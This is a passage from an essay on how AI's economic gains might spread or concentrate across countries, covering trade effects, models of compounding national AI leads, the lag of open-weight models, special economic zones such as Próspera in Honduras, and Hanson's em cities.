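When foreign producers become more efficient, importers gain if competition forces prices down. A region that buys its medicines, phones and machinery from abroad could then get more of them for the same exports. If one company owned the AI behind a product, it could keep the price high and take the benefit itself, so the winner-takes-all markets that Korinek and Stiglitz describe would be bad for buyers.

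AI could also raise demand for poor countries' natural resources. Data centres need copper and electricity, and robots need metals for their motors and batteries. UNDP cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will nearly triple by 2030. If robots made labour plentiful, the scarce inputs could become land, ore and energy, whose owners could then charge more. But Korinek and Stiglitz expect the new technologies to save resources as well as labour, for example by cutting waste. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and a copper exporter could easily do well while an oil exporter did badly.

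Only about a quarter of jobs in low-income countries are exposed to AI, so today's AI could replace fewer workers there. That low exposure is also a large part of why Cerutti and colleagues estimate such small gains for these countries.

### Who gains and who loses in the bypassed region

Many of the 4 billion people in the bypassed region farm for their own families, so wages and exchange rates abroad would affect them only a little. They would gain from cheaper phones and better advice about crops. The main danger to them would be rising land prices, because a family without written title could lose its fields to a company that wants them for a mine or a solar plant.

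If demand for resources rose, owners of land and mineral rights would gain the most. The treasury could also gain if it collected royalties honestly, but modern mines employ few people. Families with savings could share in the leading country's boom by investing in its companies, as capital owners do in the numerical example, but most households have no savings to invest abroad.

Workers in towns have more to lose. Garment workers, call-centre staff and clerks compete with AI in other countries even if their own employers never buy any. UNDP reports that women's jobs in Asia and the Pacific are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. It also reports that smartphone ownership in South Asia is as much as 40% lower among women than among men, which makes it harder for women there to benefit from AI. If investors also took their money abroad, wages would fall in businesses that had nothing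 to do with AI, such as building firms.

A government could tax those who gained and support those who lost. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, find that redistribution can ease the pressures within a country, with some loss of efficiency. Redistribution would be hard in a region where the winners keep their wealth abroad and most workers are informally employed, and Alonso and colleagues think transfers between countries on the necessary scale are much less plausible. Whether the losses last would depend partly on skills. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, suggest that countries with too little schooling and training need AI that is cheaper to learn and use, as well as access to it.

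The largest group of losers might be young people who miss out on factory jobs because companies never create them. They would stay in farming or street trading, like their parents, and would not appear in any count of jobs lost to AI.

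## When a lead fades and when it compounds

The trade models assume that the countries leading in AI become more productive, and calculate the effects on other countries. They don't model whether the lead would keep growing. With earlier technologies, followers eventually closed part of the gap, though some took more than a century. AI could be different, because a country might use it to develop better AI and to add to its workforce.

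The extreme case is what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let a country dominate the world. A country might get there through economic growth as well as through weapons, which is how people usually picture it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

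In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them never changes. AGI could alter this, because a country could turn output into more labour by building robots and data centres, and the extra labour would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to output, which gives the equation

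Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose k is 0.02 and one country starts at 1 and the other at 0.5.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 6.0 |
| 49 | 50.00 | 0.98 | 51.0 |

By year 40 the larger country is growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 1.7%. The equation makes the larger country's output infinite in year 50, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

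The smaller country never gets poorer in this example. It is always exactly 50 years behind, and in year 50 it reaches the size the larger one started at. The delay is fixed but the gap keeps widening, so it is harder than it first looked to distinguish a delay from a lasting patchwork. Davidson gives a similar illustration. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower.

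Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much. If they are right, the argument doesn't get started.

### Trade, self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

The simplest version of the argument fails because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. If the United States kept its present quarter of world output, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would bring the American share to about 72%. The same relative rise would bring China's share to two thirds.

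This is a loose analogy. Britain started from about 1% of world output, took four centuries, and acquired an empire along the way. A bloc would have less far to go, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half.

No country makes everything it needs, as the chip supply chain shows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year it would soon make up the loss. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. Davidson doesn't see dependence on trade as a serious objection, but his example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. The United States without Dutch lithography machines might lose more than the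 Netherlands would without American AI.

He takes copying far more seriously. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can study them. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model alone gave competitors useful clues. Anyone who buys access to an AI can train another AI on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

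American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI supplies thinking, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots, and any robots they build, would be in Germany, where the government could tax them. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out to outgrow authoritarian countries. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop copying.

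If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson's best answers are that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government can stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The second answer works better for a country than for an alliance.

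### Space as a way to make a lead permanent

Growth on Earth would eventually run into physical limits, and followers could then catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country took 90% of the solar system's energy while producing 90% of world output, it would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources.

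It is less clear that space could create dominance. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the resources in space, especially if other countries anticipated the expansion. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. The argument also depends on a space industry far beyond today's, so it is relevant to how long a lead would last but hardly to who would gain one.

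### Whether copying could keep up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow to matter. Engineers need months or years to take apart and copy a foreign product. If AI speeds up the leader's research a hundredfold while engineers elsewhere still work at human speed, a six-month lead is worth about 50 years of ordinary progress, and any copy would be obsolete before it was ready. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets that employees now know. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it were far enough ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

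Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, either their own or the leader's. Someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. He also expected companies such as ASML to have bargaining power, since they could wait six months and deal with whoever came second.

Much of the disagreement is about whether other countries would have comparable AI during the decisive months, and the rest is about how fast factories and robots could multiply. Nobody has data on either question. Davidson considers a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before its competitors catch up. To match the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion, its capital would have to double every month. He estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later added that the company's AI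 would be considerably better than AI at that point, which makes monthly doubling more plausible.

### Three gaps that feed one another

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) models how a lead can either fade or compound. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance in any period that matters strategically, barring a large outside shock. The term refers to the leader's ability to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

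The model has two competing blocs and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap (Δx) is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap (Δz) is how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap (Δh) is the leader's advantage in chips, data centres and power. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much.

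The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·Δz
- change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz, minus a brake that applies when Δz is larger than Δh
- change in Δh = μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Here Δy is the income gap, which equals Δx + Δz if investment adjusts quickly. The three λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A gap with a negative λ shrinks, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware.

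Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that the technology and deployment gaps would both shrink if nothing linked them. The technology gap widens only if learning from use outweighs the shrinkage, which requires Δz/Δx to be greater than |λx|/β. The deployment gap widens only if Δz/Δx is less than ρ/|λz|. Both can be true at once only if |λx|/β is less than ρ/|λz|, which rearranges to

βρ > λxλz

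When hardware is scarce, a bloc can only use as much AI as it has chips to run. The loop then passes through hardware. Extra income buys chips, the chips run more AI, and the experience improves the technology. The same reasoning, with Δh in place of Δz, gives

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of invented values. The table applies both conditions to each set, with the left side of the inequality first.

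| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall: AI progress stalls | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Fades |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Compounds only if hardware is plentiful |
| Development flywheel: use rapidly improves AI | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Compounds |
| Intelligence explosion: AI improves itself | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Compounds |

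In the "stable gap" case all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the lead compounds, and the gaps eventually grow by about 13% a year. With scarce hardware they shrink, but only by about 2% a year, so a fourfold lead in income would take more than 30 years to become a twofold one. Because the gap closes so slowly, Sytsma can call it stable over his 20-year horizon, and people in the follower bloc would hardly notice the change.

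A chip shortage therefore protects the follower in this case, but only narrowly. If μ rose from 0.05 to about 0.065 because the leader put more of its income into hardware, the lead would compound despite the shortage. Sytsma concludes that hardware limits can protect the leader's position. Slow capital markets make less difference. When hardware is plentiful, they only delay the divergence.

### What the simulations found

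Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, simulating 20 years in each run. The system converged in 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end.

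Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included self-improving AI (a positive λx), and nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware. The leader took about 10 years on average to reach that gap with self-improvement and somewhat longer without it.

These shares depend on how λx was sampled, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in 62.5% of draws, and in this model a positive λx always produces divergence. Roughly 2,500 runs must have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did. Reweighting the same runs to assume a 10% chance that AI would improve itself in this way lowers the share that reach a hundredfold gap from about half to about 13%.

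The range for λx is poorly supported. For the lower end, Sytsma drew on studies of how quickly research loses its value. For the upper end, he assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. These assumptions give the rate at which the gap would grow, but λx is that rate divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

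Because nobody has measured β or ρ, Sytsma lets each range from 0 to 1. At the midpoints of those ranges, βρ is 0.25, more than twice the largest value λxλz can take when λx and λz are both negative. So with plentiful hardware, the lead compounds in most runs partly because of the ranges he chose. He presents the results as possible outcomes and does not claim to forecast.

He also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and slows its building of new capacity. Its most forceful version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI but only 12% of those with it. The other policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in 19% and 1% of those runs, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and forceful denial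 at an early stage prevented the gap in about a quarter of the runs with self-improving AI. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, but most countries control nothing comparable that they could deny the leader. The model also leaves out how the leader would respond.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that the two blocs don't trade goods with each other, which rules out the cheaper imports that might help a follower. If followers copied faster as the gap widened, the gap would level off at some very large size instead of growing without limit. The model describes only relative income, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could still be getting richer, as the smaller country does in Davidson's equation.

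Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators intend and that nobody misuses it. These assumptions rule out a region like the stricken one. They also rule out the possibility that the leader itself suffers the catastrophe because it raced ahead with the least-tested systems.

### How far behind open models are

The closest thing to a measurement of λx comes from open-weight models, which show how long a capability stays with the companies that first produced it.

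Open models' lag behind closed ones shortened considerably after 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, though it did not fully catch up. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Epoch AI later put the average lag on its combined index of many tests at three months, or about 7 points, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points. The gap has therefore stayed about the same size since 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull ahead.

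Averages hide longer lags on particular skills. In research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. On security-detection tasks, by contrast, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that the best open and best closed models were within 0.04 of each other on every measure, where a perfect score is 1. Two models of each kind got a perfect score at one stage, so that stage was too easy to separate them. The typical closed model still outscored the typical open one at most stages.

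The way researchers define the lag also tends to make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. They usually take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. yaroslavvb (2026) used this method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to calculate that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it scored 51 on a widely used index and GPT-5.4 had done as well 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match it. The comparison also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves or share only with chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

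### What limits the followers

Followers seem to need much less computing power than leaders to reach a given level. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released the previous August, is more than 11 times as high, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. The two models' scores on the index, 148 and 150, are too close to show which is more capable. Davidson would expect this pattern if copying takes fewer resources than discovery. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that everyone needs, so copying may explain only part of the difference.

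Matching an older model cheaply is easier than overtaking the newest one. Followers would probably need more chips to overtake it, and Chinese developers are short of them. However, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* does not rule out that an open model could take the lead and still be much cheaper.

Open models also narrow only one of Sytsma's three gaps. A country that downloads a model has caught up in technology but still needs chips to run it and firms that know how to use it. Small models reduce the need for chips. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A clinic or school could therefore run AI as capable as last year's best models on one good computer, but a national research programme would need more computing power.

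Price may matter as much as capability in the adopter and bypassed regions, because AI is worth buying there only if it is cheap relative to local wages. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

All of this depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Beijing might restrict exports, and a developer that pulled ahead might sell access instead. Some governments would welcome that, because downloadable models spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

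The present lag would also matter more if progress were much faster. Four months is a small lead now, but if AI sped up research a hundredfold, as in Kokotajlo's example, a four-month lead would equal about 33 years of progress at today's pace. To stay as close to the leader as they are now, followers would have to cut the lag to little more than a day.

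## Zones, charter cities and network states as AI-rich enclaves

One part of a country could pull ahead while the rest falls behind. A government in the bypassed region could let a foreign company build data centres, robot factories and housing for engineers on a stretch of coast, under rules that apply nowhere else in the country. People living nearby could still be farming by hand. The stretch of coast would be an *AI-rich enclave*, a small territory with dense AI use and its own rules, inside or beside a poorer economy.

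National statistics would describe such a place badly. If 5 million newcomers in enclaves earned $200,000 each, they would add about $250 to the average income of the bypassed region's 4 billion people, even if nobody outside the enclaves earned more.

### What each side puts in

The host government usually grants land and some tax relief. It may also promise a power supply and accept separate laws, ranging from simpler customs forms to private courts. The operator brings money, equipment, know-how and customers abroad.

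The host country agrees because it expects some of the gains to spread beyond the enclave. People nearby can get jobs there, local firms can sell it food or building materials, and the treasury can collect taxes and fees. The host can also learn from it, as when an engineer leaves to start her own company or a ministry copies a rule that worked. Any of these benefits can fail to appear. An operator that imports its materials buys little locally, and foreign managers on short contracts take their experience home.

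### From customs zones to private countries

The most common arrangement is the *special economic zone*, where a government relaxes some of its rules, typically on tax, customs and foreign ownership, but its courts and criminal law still apply. *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* (Wang, 2019) cites a World Bank count of about 3,000 zones in 135 countries in 2008.

A *charter city* goes much further. Starting in 2009, the economist Paul Romer proposed that a poor country set aside empty land and adopt a charter of rules for it before anyone moved in. A foreign government with trusted institutions would guarantee the charter. His model was Hong Kong, which Britain ran and whose methods China later borrowed for its first zones. Critics saw this as colonialism. Romer replied that the arrangement rested on consent, because the host country would invite the guarantor and residents would choose to come.

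In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that a community first form online, then jointly pay for property in many places, link these places into one society over the internet, and finally seek diplomatic recognition from existing states. No community has completed these steps. Until one does, its buildings remain under the law of the countries where they stand, so its members would have to bargain with each country separately.

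The writer Curtis Yarvin wanted to replace states. In *Patchwork* (2008) he imagined tens of thousands of small sovereign territories, each run for profit by a company. Residents would have no vote, but they could leave, and he expected competition for them to keep the companies well behaved. His proposal differs from a patchwork outcome because it describes a form of government, and all of its territories might be rich.

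AI would weaken the check Yarvin relied on. A company that needs workers loses something when they leave, but a company with robots might prefer that they leave. Yarvin did consider residents who cost a territory more than they bring in. In a passage that is partly satire, he suggested sealing them in cells and giving them virtual reality.

Governments have also begun to make special laws for data centres. Estonia keeps copies of state records in a *data embassy*, a server room in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian permission. This arrangement applies foreign law to some machines but not to any residents. In 2025 Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under another country's law. Britain's AI Growth Zones, the first at Culham in Oxfordshire, are much more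 modest, offering faster planning decisions and grid connections under British law.

The campus in Abu Dhabi is subject to both Emirati and American law, without a formal transfer of jurisdiction. The land and the main developer, G42, are Emirati, but American companies are to operate much of the computing, and American export law limits who may use the chips. A host can therefore keep full formal sovereignty over a site and still need a foreign government's approval for what happens there.

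### How far the gains travel

The best evidence on whether zones help their surroundings comes from China, which opened them in waves from 1979, first on the coast and later inland. *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones* (Wang, 2013) uses this timing to compare changes in municipalities that got a zone early and in those that got one later. The early municipalities also had better roads, ports and telephone networks, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment.

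A municipality's own zone raised its foreign investment per head by 112% on average, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew away 33%. Wang concludes that zones create more investment than they divert. This is less certain for a whole region than for one municipality, because a zone can have several neighbours. If every municipality started at 100, one with a zone would gain 112, but if that zone took 33 from each of four neighbours, they would lose 132 between them.

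Wages in the host municipalities rose by more than the local cost of living, and productivity growth was 1.6 percentage points higher. Later zones raised wages less and distorted investment more, probably because firms could easily choose among zones. A poor country that opens an AI zone after many others exist might also see smaller wage gains and larger distortions.

In *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019) compared villages inside the zones that China created between 2005 and 2008 (42% of the total) with villages outside them over the same years. After two years, the zone villages had 58% more capital, 35% more employment and 49% more output, and wages were 2.9% higher. These figures imply that output per worker rose by about 10%, so workers received a fairly small part of the gain. Counting tax concessions as the main cost, Lu and colleagues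 estimate a net benefit of $15.62 billion over three years. New firms account for most of the effect, and some of them might otherwise have opened elsewhere in China.

China may have been unusually well suited to zones. *Toward Economically Dynamic Special Economic Zones in Emerging Countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) studied 346 zones in 22 countries, using satellite measurements of light at night to track activity because few zones publish reliable output figures. It found that growth was hard to sustain after the early years and that larger zones did better. Attempts to move zones into high technology often had disappointing results, and generous tax breaks showed little benefit. Cheap labour, nearby markets and existing industry mattered more. A companion study by Frick and Rodríguez-Pose found that areas around the zones also grew, but that the effect faded quickly with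 distance.

Light at night would be a poor measure of activity in an AI zone, because a windowless data centre can use as much electricity as a city while giving off only about as much light as a car park.

Angola's oil industry shows what can happen when an enclave needs almost nothing from its host country. James Ferguson's *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005) describes how investment in Africa goes to guarded sites and skips the land between them. Angola's oil was mostly offshore, and companies shipped equipment straight to the platforms while foreign crews came and went on rotation. After some 25 years of booming production, most Angolans were still desperately poor. Ferguson contrasts this with Zambia's copper mining, where companies once built whole towns, with schools and hospitals, for their large workforces.

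He argues from cases and does not estimate how Angola would have fared without oil. Angola's government also collected a great deal of oil money during years of civil war, so the failure lay partly in how it used the revenue. That is a discouraging precedent for a state that hopes to fund itself with fees from data centres.

### Próspera in Honduras

The most ambitious attempt so far to create a place with its own laws is Próspera, a private city on the Honduran island of Roatán with some land on the mainland. Its backers include investment funds linked to Peter Thiel and to Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, but it isn't an AI enclave. It is useful mainly as a test of how secure such an arrangement is.

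Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow Romer's cities. The government's version had no foreign guarantor, and Romer withdrew in 2012, complaining that officials had signed an agreement without telling the commission meant to oversee it. That October the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it passed a very similar scheme, renamed the ZEDE (employment and economic development zone). Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account, calls the removal a technical coup.

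The new law gave the zones their own courts, taxes, customs and police, and required binding arbitration for contract and property disputes. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that under Próspera's charter, a private arbitration service handles any dispute arising in the city unless the parties have agreed otherwise. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock protested in 2020 that nobody had properly consulted them.

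The Honduran Congress repealed the zone law in 2022 under a new president, Xiomara Castro. That December, the company behind the Próspera zone filed an arbitration claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. According to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, the Supreme Court agreed unanimously in September 2024 that the zones were unconstitutional and ruled by eight votes to seven that they had been void from the start.

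The arbitration continued regardless. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected Honduras's argument that the investors should have gone to Honduran courts first. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), it refused to decide the country's other objections before the main case. One of these is that Próspera was never set up as the zone law required, which the tribunal thought was too entangled with the facts to judge separately.

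The sum at stake has changed a great deal. The Mealey's report *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) put it at $10.7 billion, nearly a third of Honduras's annual output. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* gives about $1.63 billion, still around $150 per Honduran. The company's chief executive, Erick Brimen, argues that the zone law promised a transition of at least ten years and that treaties protect existing investors for fifty. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, replies that the court can annul a law retroactively and that nobody has taken the investors' property. He accepts that they have grounds for a claim but says they must prove their loss.

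Relations worsened again in September 2026. After Próspera announced that it had appointed its own civil prosecutor, state lawyers filed a criminal complaint accusing two people linked to the zone of treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo reported that the company, which is not a party to the complaint, proposed talks and offered to bring in more than $1 billion of investment if it could reach a deal. In October the attorney general said he would listen but had to enforce the court's ruling. At the end of that month, firms in the zone were still operating, but without the legal regime that had attracted them, and the tribunal had not decided the main case.

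By Brimen's own count, Próspera had about 600 registered companies and 3,500 jobs at its peak, which is less than 0.1% of Honduras's workforce. He has forecast that the model could create 5 million jobs within 10 to 20 years, roughly the size of the country's entire workforce today.

### Few jobs, large electricity bills

Most zones promise jobs. A data centre provides construction work, but needs very few people once it is built. The one-gigawatt site priced earlier costs about $10 billion a year before electricity. Suppose it has 500 permanent staff, runs non-stop and makes a profit of $1.5 billion a year.

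| Yearly payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings, mostly from abroad | $10,000 million |
| Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour | $530 million |
| Tax at 15% of profit | $225 million |
| A levy of one cent per kilowatt-hour | $88 million |
| Wages of 500 staff at $60,000 | $30 million |

Each permanent job needs $100 million of investment. It would take seven of these sites, costing $350 billion in total, to match the number of jobs Próspera claims. A modest levy on electricity would bring the host nearly three times as much as the wages, and a tax on profit over seven times as much, but tax is the main thing hosts usually offer to give up. The electricity payments might not stay in the country either, if a foreign firm owned the power station or the station burned imported gas.

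Lu and colleagues found that Chinese zones did more for capital-intensive industries than for labour-intensive ones. A government that judges its zone by the amount invested might therefore consider data centres a great success. Data centres would also spread fewer skills, because skills spread partly through people who change jobs, and there would be few such people. The most valuable knowledge would be in a model that the operator keeps secret.

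If robots could also build and repair things, an enclave would need few local suppliers. It might need only land, energy and minerals from its host, which would make it similar to Angola's oil platforms.

AI could strengthen other links, though. A site that pays for new power lines can make it cheaper to connect towns along the way, provided it doesn't take all the power. Rich residents would want restaurants, childcare and other services from people. The host could also copy rules that the enclave had tried first, such as a law that lets an AI system prescribe common medicines. It wouldn't need its own chips to do this, since a nurse outside the enclave could use the same system over a phone connection.

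The host would gain bargaining power after construction. Beforehand, the operator can choose among many countries, but afterwards it has $50 billion of equipment that it can't easily move, so it is less able to leave than a garment company would be. But AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a host that raised its charges too far would soon be left with obsolete machines.

### Hanson's machine cities

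The economist Robin Hanson works out an extreme version in unusual detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book supposes that people learn to scan particular human brains and run them as software before they can build human-level AI any other way. These emulations, or *ems*, can copy themselves, so their wages fall to little more than the cost of running them. Most ems descend from a few hundred especially productive humans. Ems live and work in a few very dense, hot cities, while most humans live far away, and much of the land in between can stay as it was.

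The cities are dense partly because ems think fast. Hanson's typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. A signal takes a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres and back, which would feel like 100 seconds to the em. At 100 kilometres, the delay would feel like one second. Remote access that is good enough for humans would therefore frustrate ems, so machines would cluster even if people did not.

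In Hanson's em economy, humans can no longer earn a living by working, so they live on what they own. Hanson expects this economy to double about every month, so if investments grew as fast as the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. A family that owned nothing would still have nothing, and could starve without charity. Half of humanity might be in that position if it resembled the bypassed region. Wages, suppliers and learning would no longer connect the cities to their surroundings, leaving ownership as almost the only link.

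Hanson argues that ems would respect human property because they would depend on the same legal institutions to protect their own. This is the weakest part of his account for anyone outside the cities, since the ems could change those institutions without human agreement. The em era might also last only a year or two in human time. His conclusions about ems may not apply to other kinds of AI, which might run more slowly, belong to one company, or earn no wages. The argument about signal delay would still apply to any AI that had to work closely with others at high speed.

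### Experiment or exit

Supporters see enclaves as a way for a government to try a policy in one place first, since changing national law is slow and risky. China did this with foreign investment and then extended what worked. Wang attributes much of the benefit of Chinese zones to their better institutions compared with the rest of the country, and expects zones in rich countries to do more harm than good. By that reasoning, bypassed regions have the most to gain from zones.

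A government has to be able to stop an experiment with zones. China could close or change a zone because it had never given up authority over it. Honduras tried to end its zones and now faces a claim for $1.63 billion. But nobody will build a city on a promise that the next parliament can break. A fixed term, with an early termination fee agreed in advance, would give each side part of what it wants. Honduras's experience suggests that how a law is passed also matters. Its Congress removed the judges who had blocked the zones, which gave opponents a lasting reason to treat the whole arrangement as illegitimate.

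Critics mainly worry that the people and companies best able to pay for a country's schools and power grid could move their income into an enclave, and would then have less reason to care whether the schools and grid outside worked. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, argues more generally that the customers most likely to abandon a failing service are often those who would have complained most effectively.

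Defenders answer that wealthy people can already move to Dubai or Singapore, and that a zone at home keeps some of their spending in the country. This argument is reasonable for a few thousand engineers but much less convincing for a company that sells AI services from inside the zone to customers outside it, because the treasury would lose tax on business done with the country's own citizens. The government could treat those sales as imports and tax them at the zone's border, if it could track them.

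Democratic control is a harder problem. The people of Crawfish Rock lived there before Próspera arrived, so Romer's defence of charter cities, that everyone in them has chosen to live there, does not apply to them. An enclave can raise its neighbours' rents, draw on their water and change who governs the next village, yet they can neither vote in it nor refuse to join it. Giving them a vote on the original charter and a share of its revenue would partly answer this objection, and would cost an AI company far less than a year's delay in getting electricity.

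## What could spread AI's gains across borders

A host country can tax an enclave on its own soil, unless it has signed that right away. It has much less power over a developer whose offices, chips and shareholders are all abroad. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, counts 193 countries with no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate. He thinks they have more to fear than American workers do, because American voters can demand a share of the profits from a government that taxes the developers. People elsewhere can't vote for that government, so any share they get has to come through trade, gifts or agreements.

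### What Leicht expects by default

Leicht assumes that AI will keep improving, that American developers will collect most of the gains, and that whoever uses the best models will accumulate wealth and power. If so, he argues, countries without frontier AI will get most of the risk and little of the benefit. Criminals can use AI against people anywhere, and exporters everywhere will have to compete with firms that use better models.

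Access to those models is less certain. Developers and the US government have reasons to ration it, because rivals can train their own models on the answers, customers can misuse the models, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone. When Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April 2026, its customer list included no firm or government outside the United States.

A lag of a few months matters most where AI systems compete directly with one another, as in cyber defence or financial trading. A hospital can probably manage with a model that is a few months old. The size of the problem depends heavily on how many fields resemble cyber defence, and Leicht accepts that nobody yet knows this.

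Countries on Leicht's "permanent periphery" would keep growing at roughly the pace of the industrial era but lose influence as the leader pulled away. They sound more like the adopter region than the bypassed one. Leicht writes mostly about *middle powers*, countries such as Germany or South Korea that have advanced economies but no frontier AI, and says poorer countries have fewer options.

### A promise to share profits

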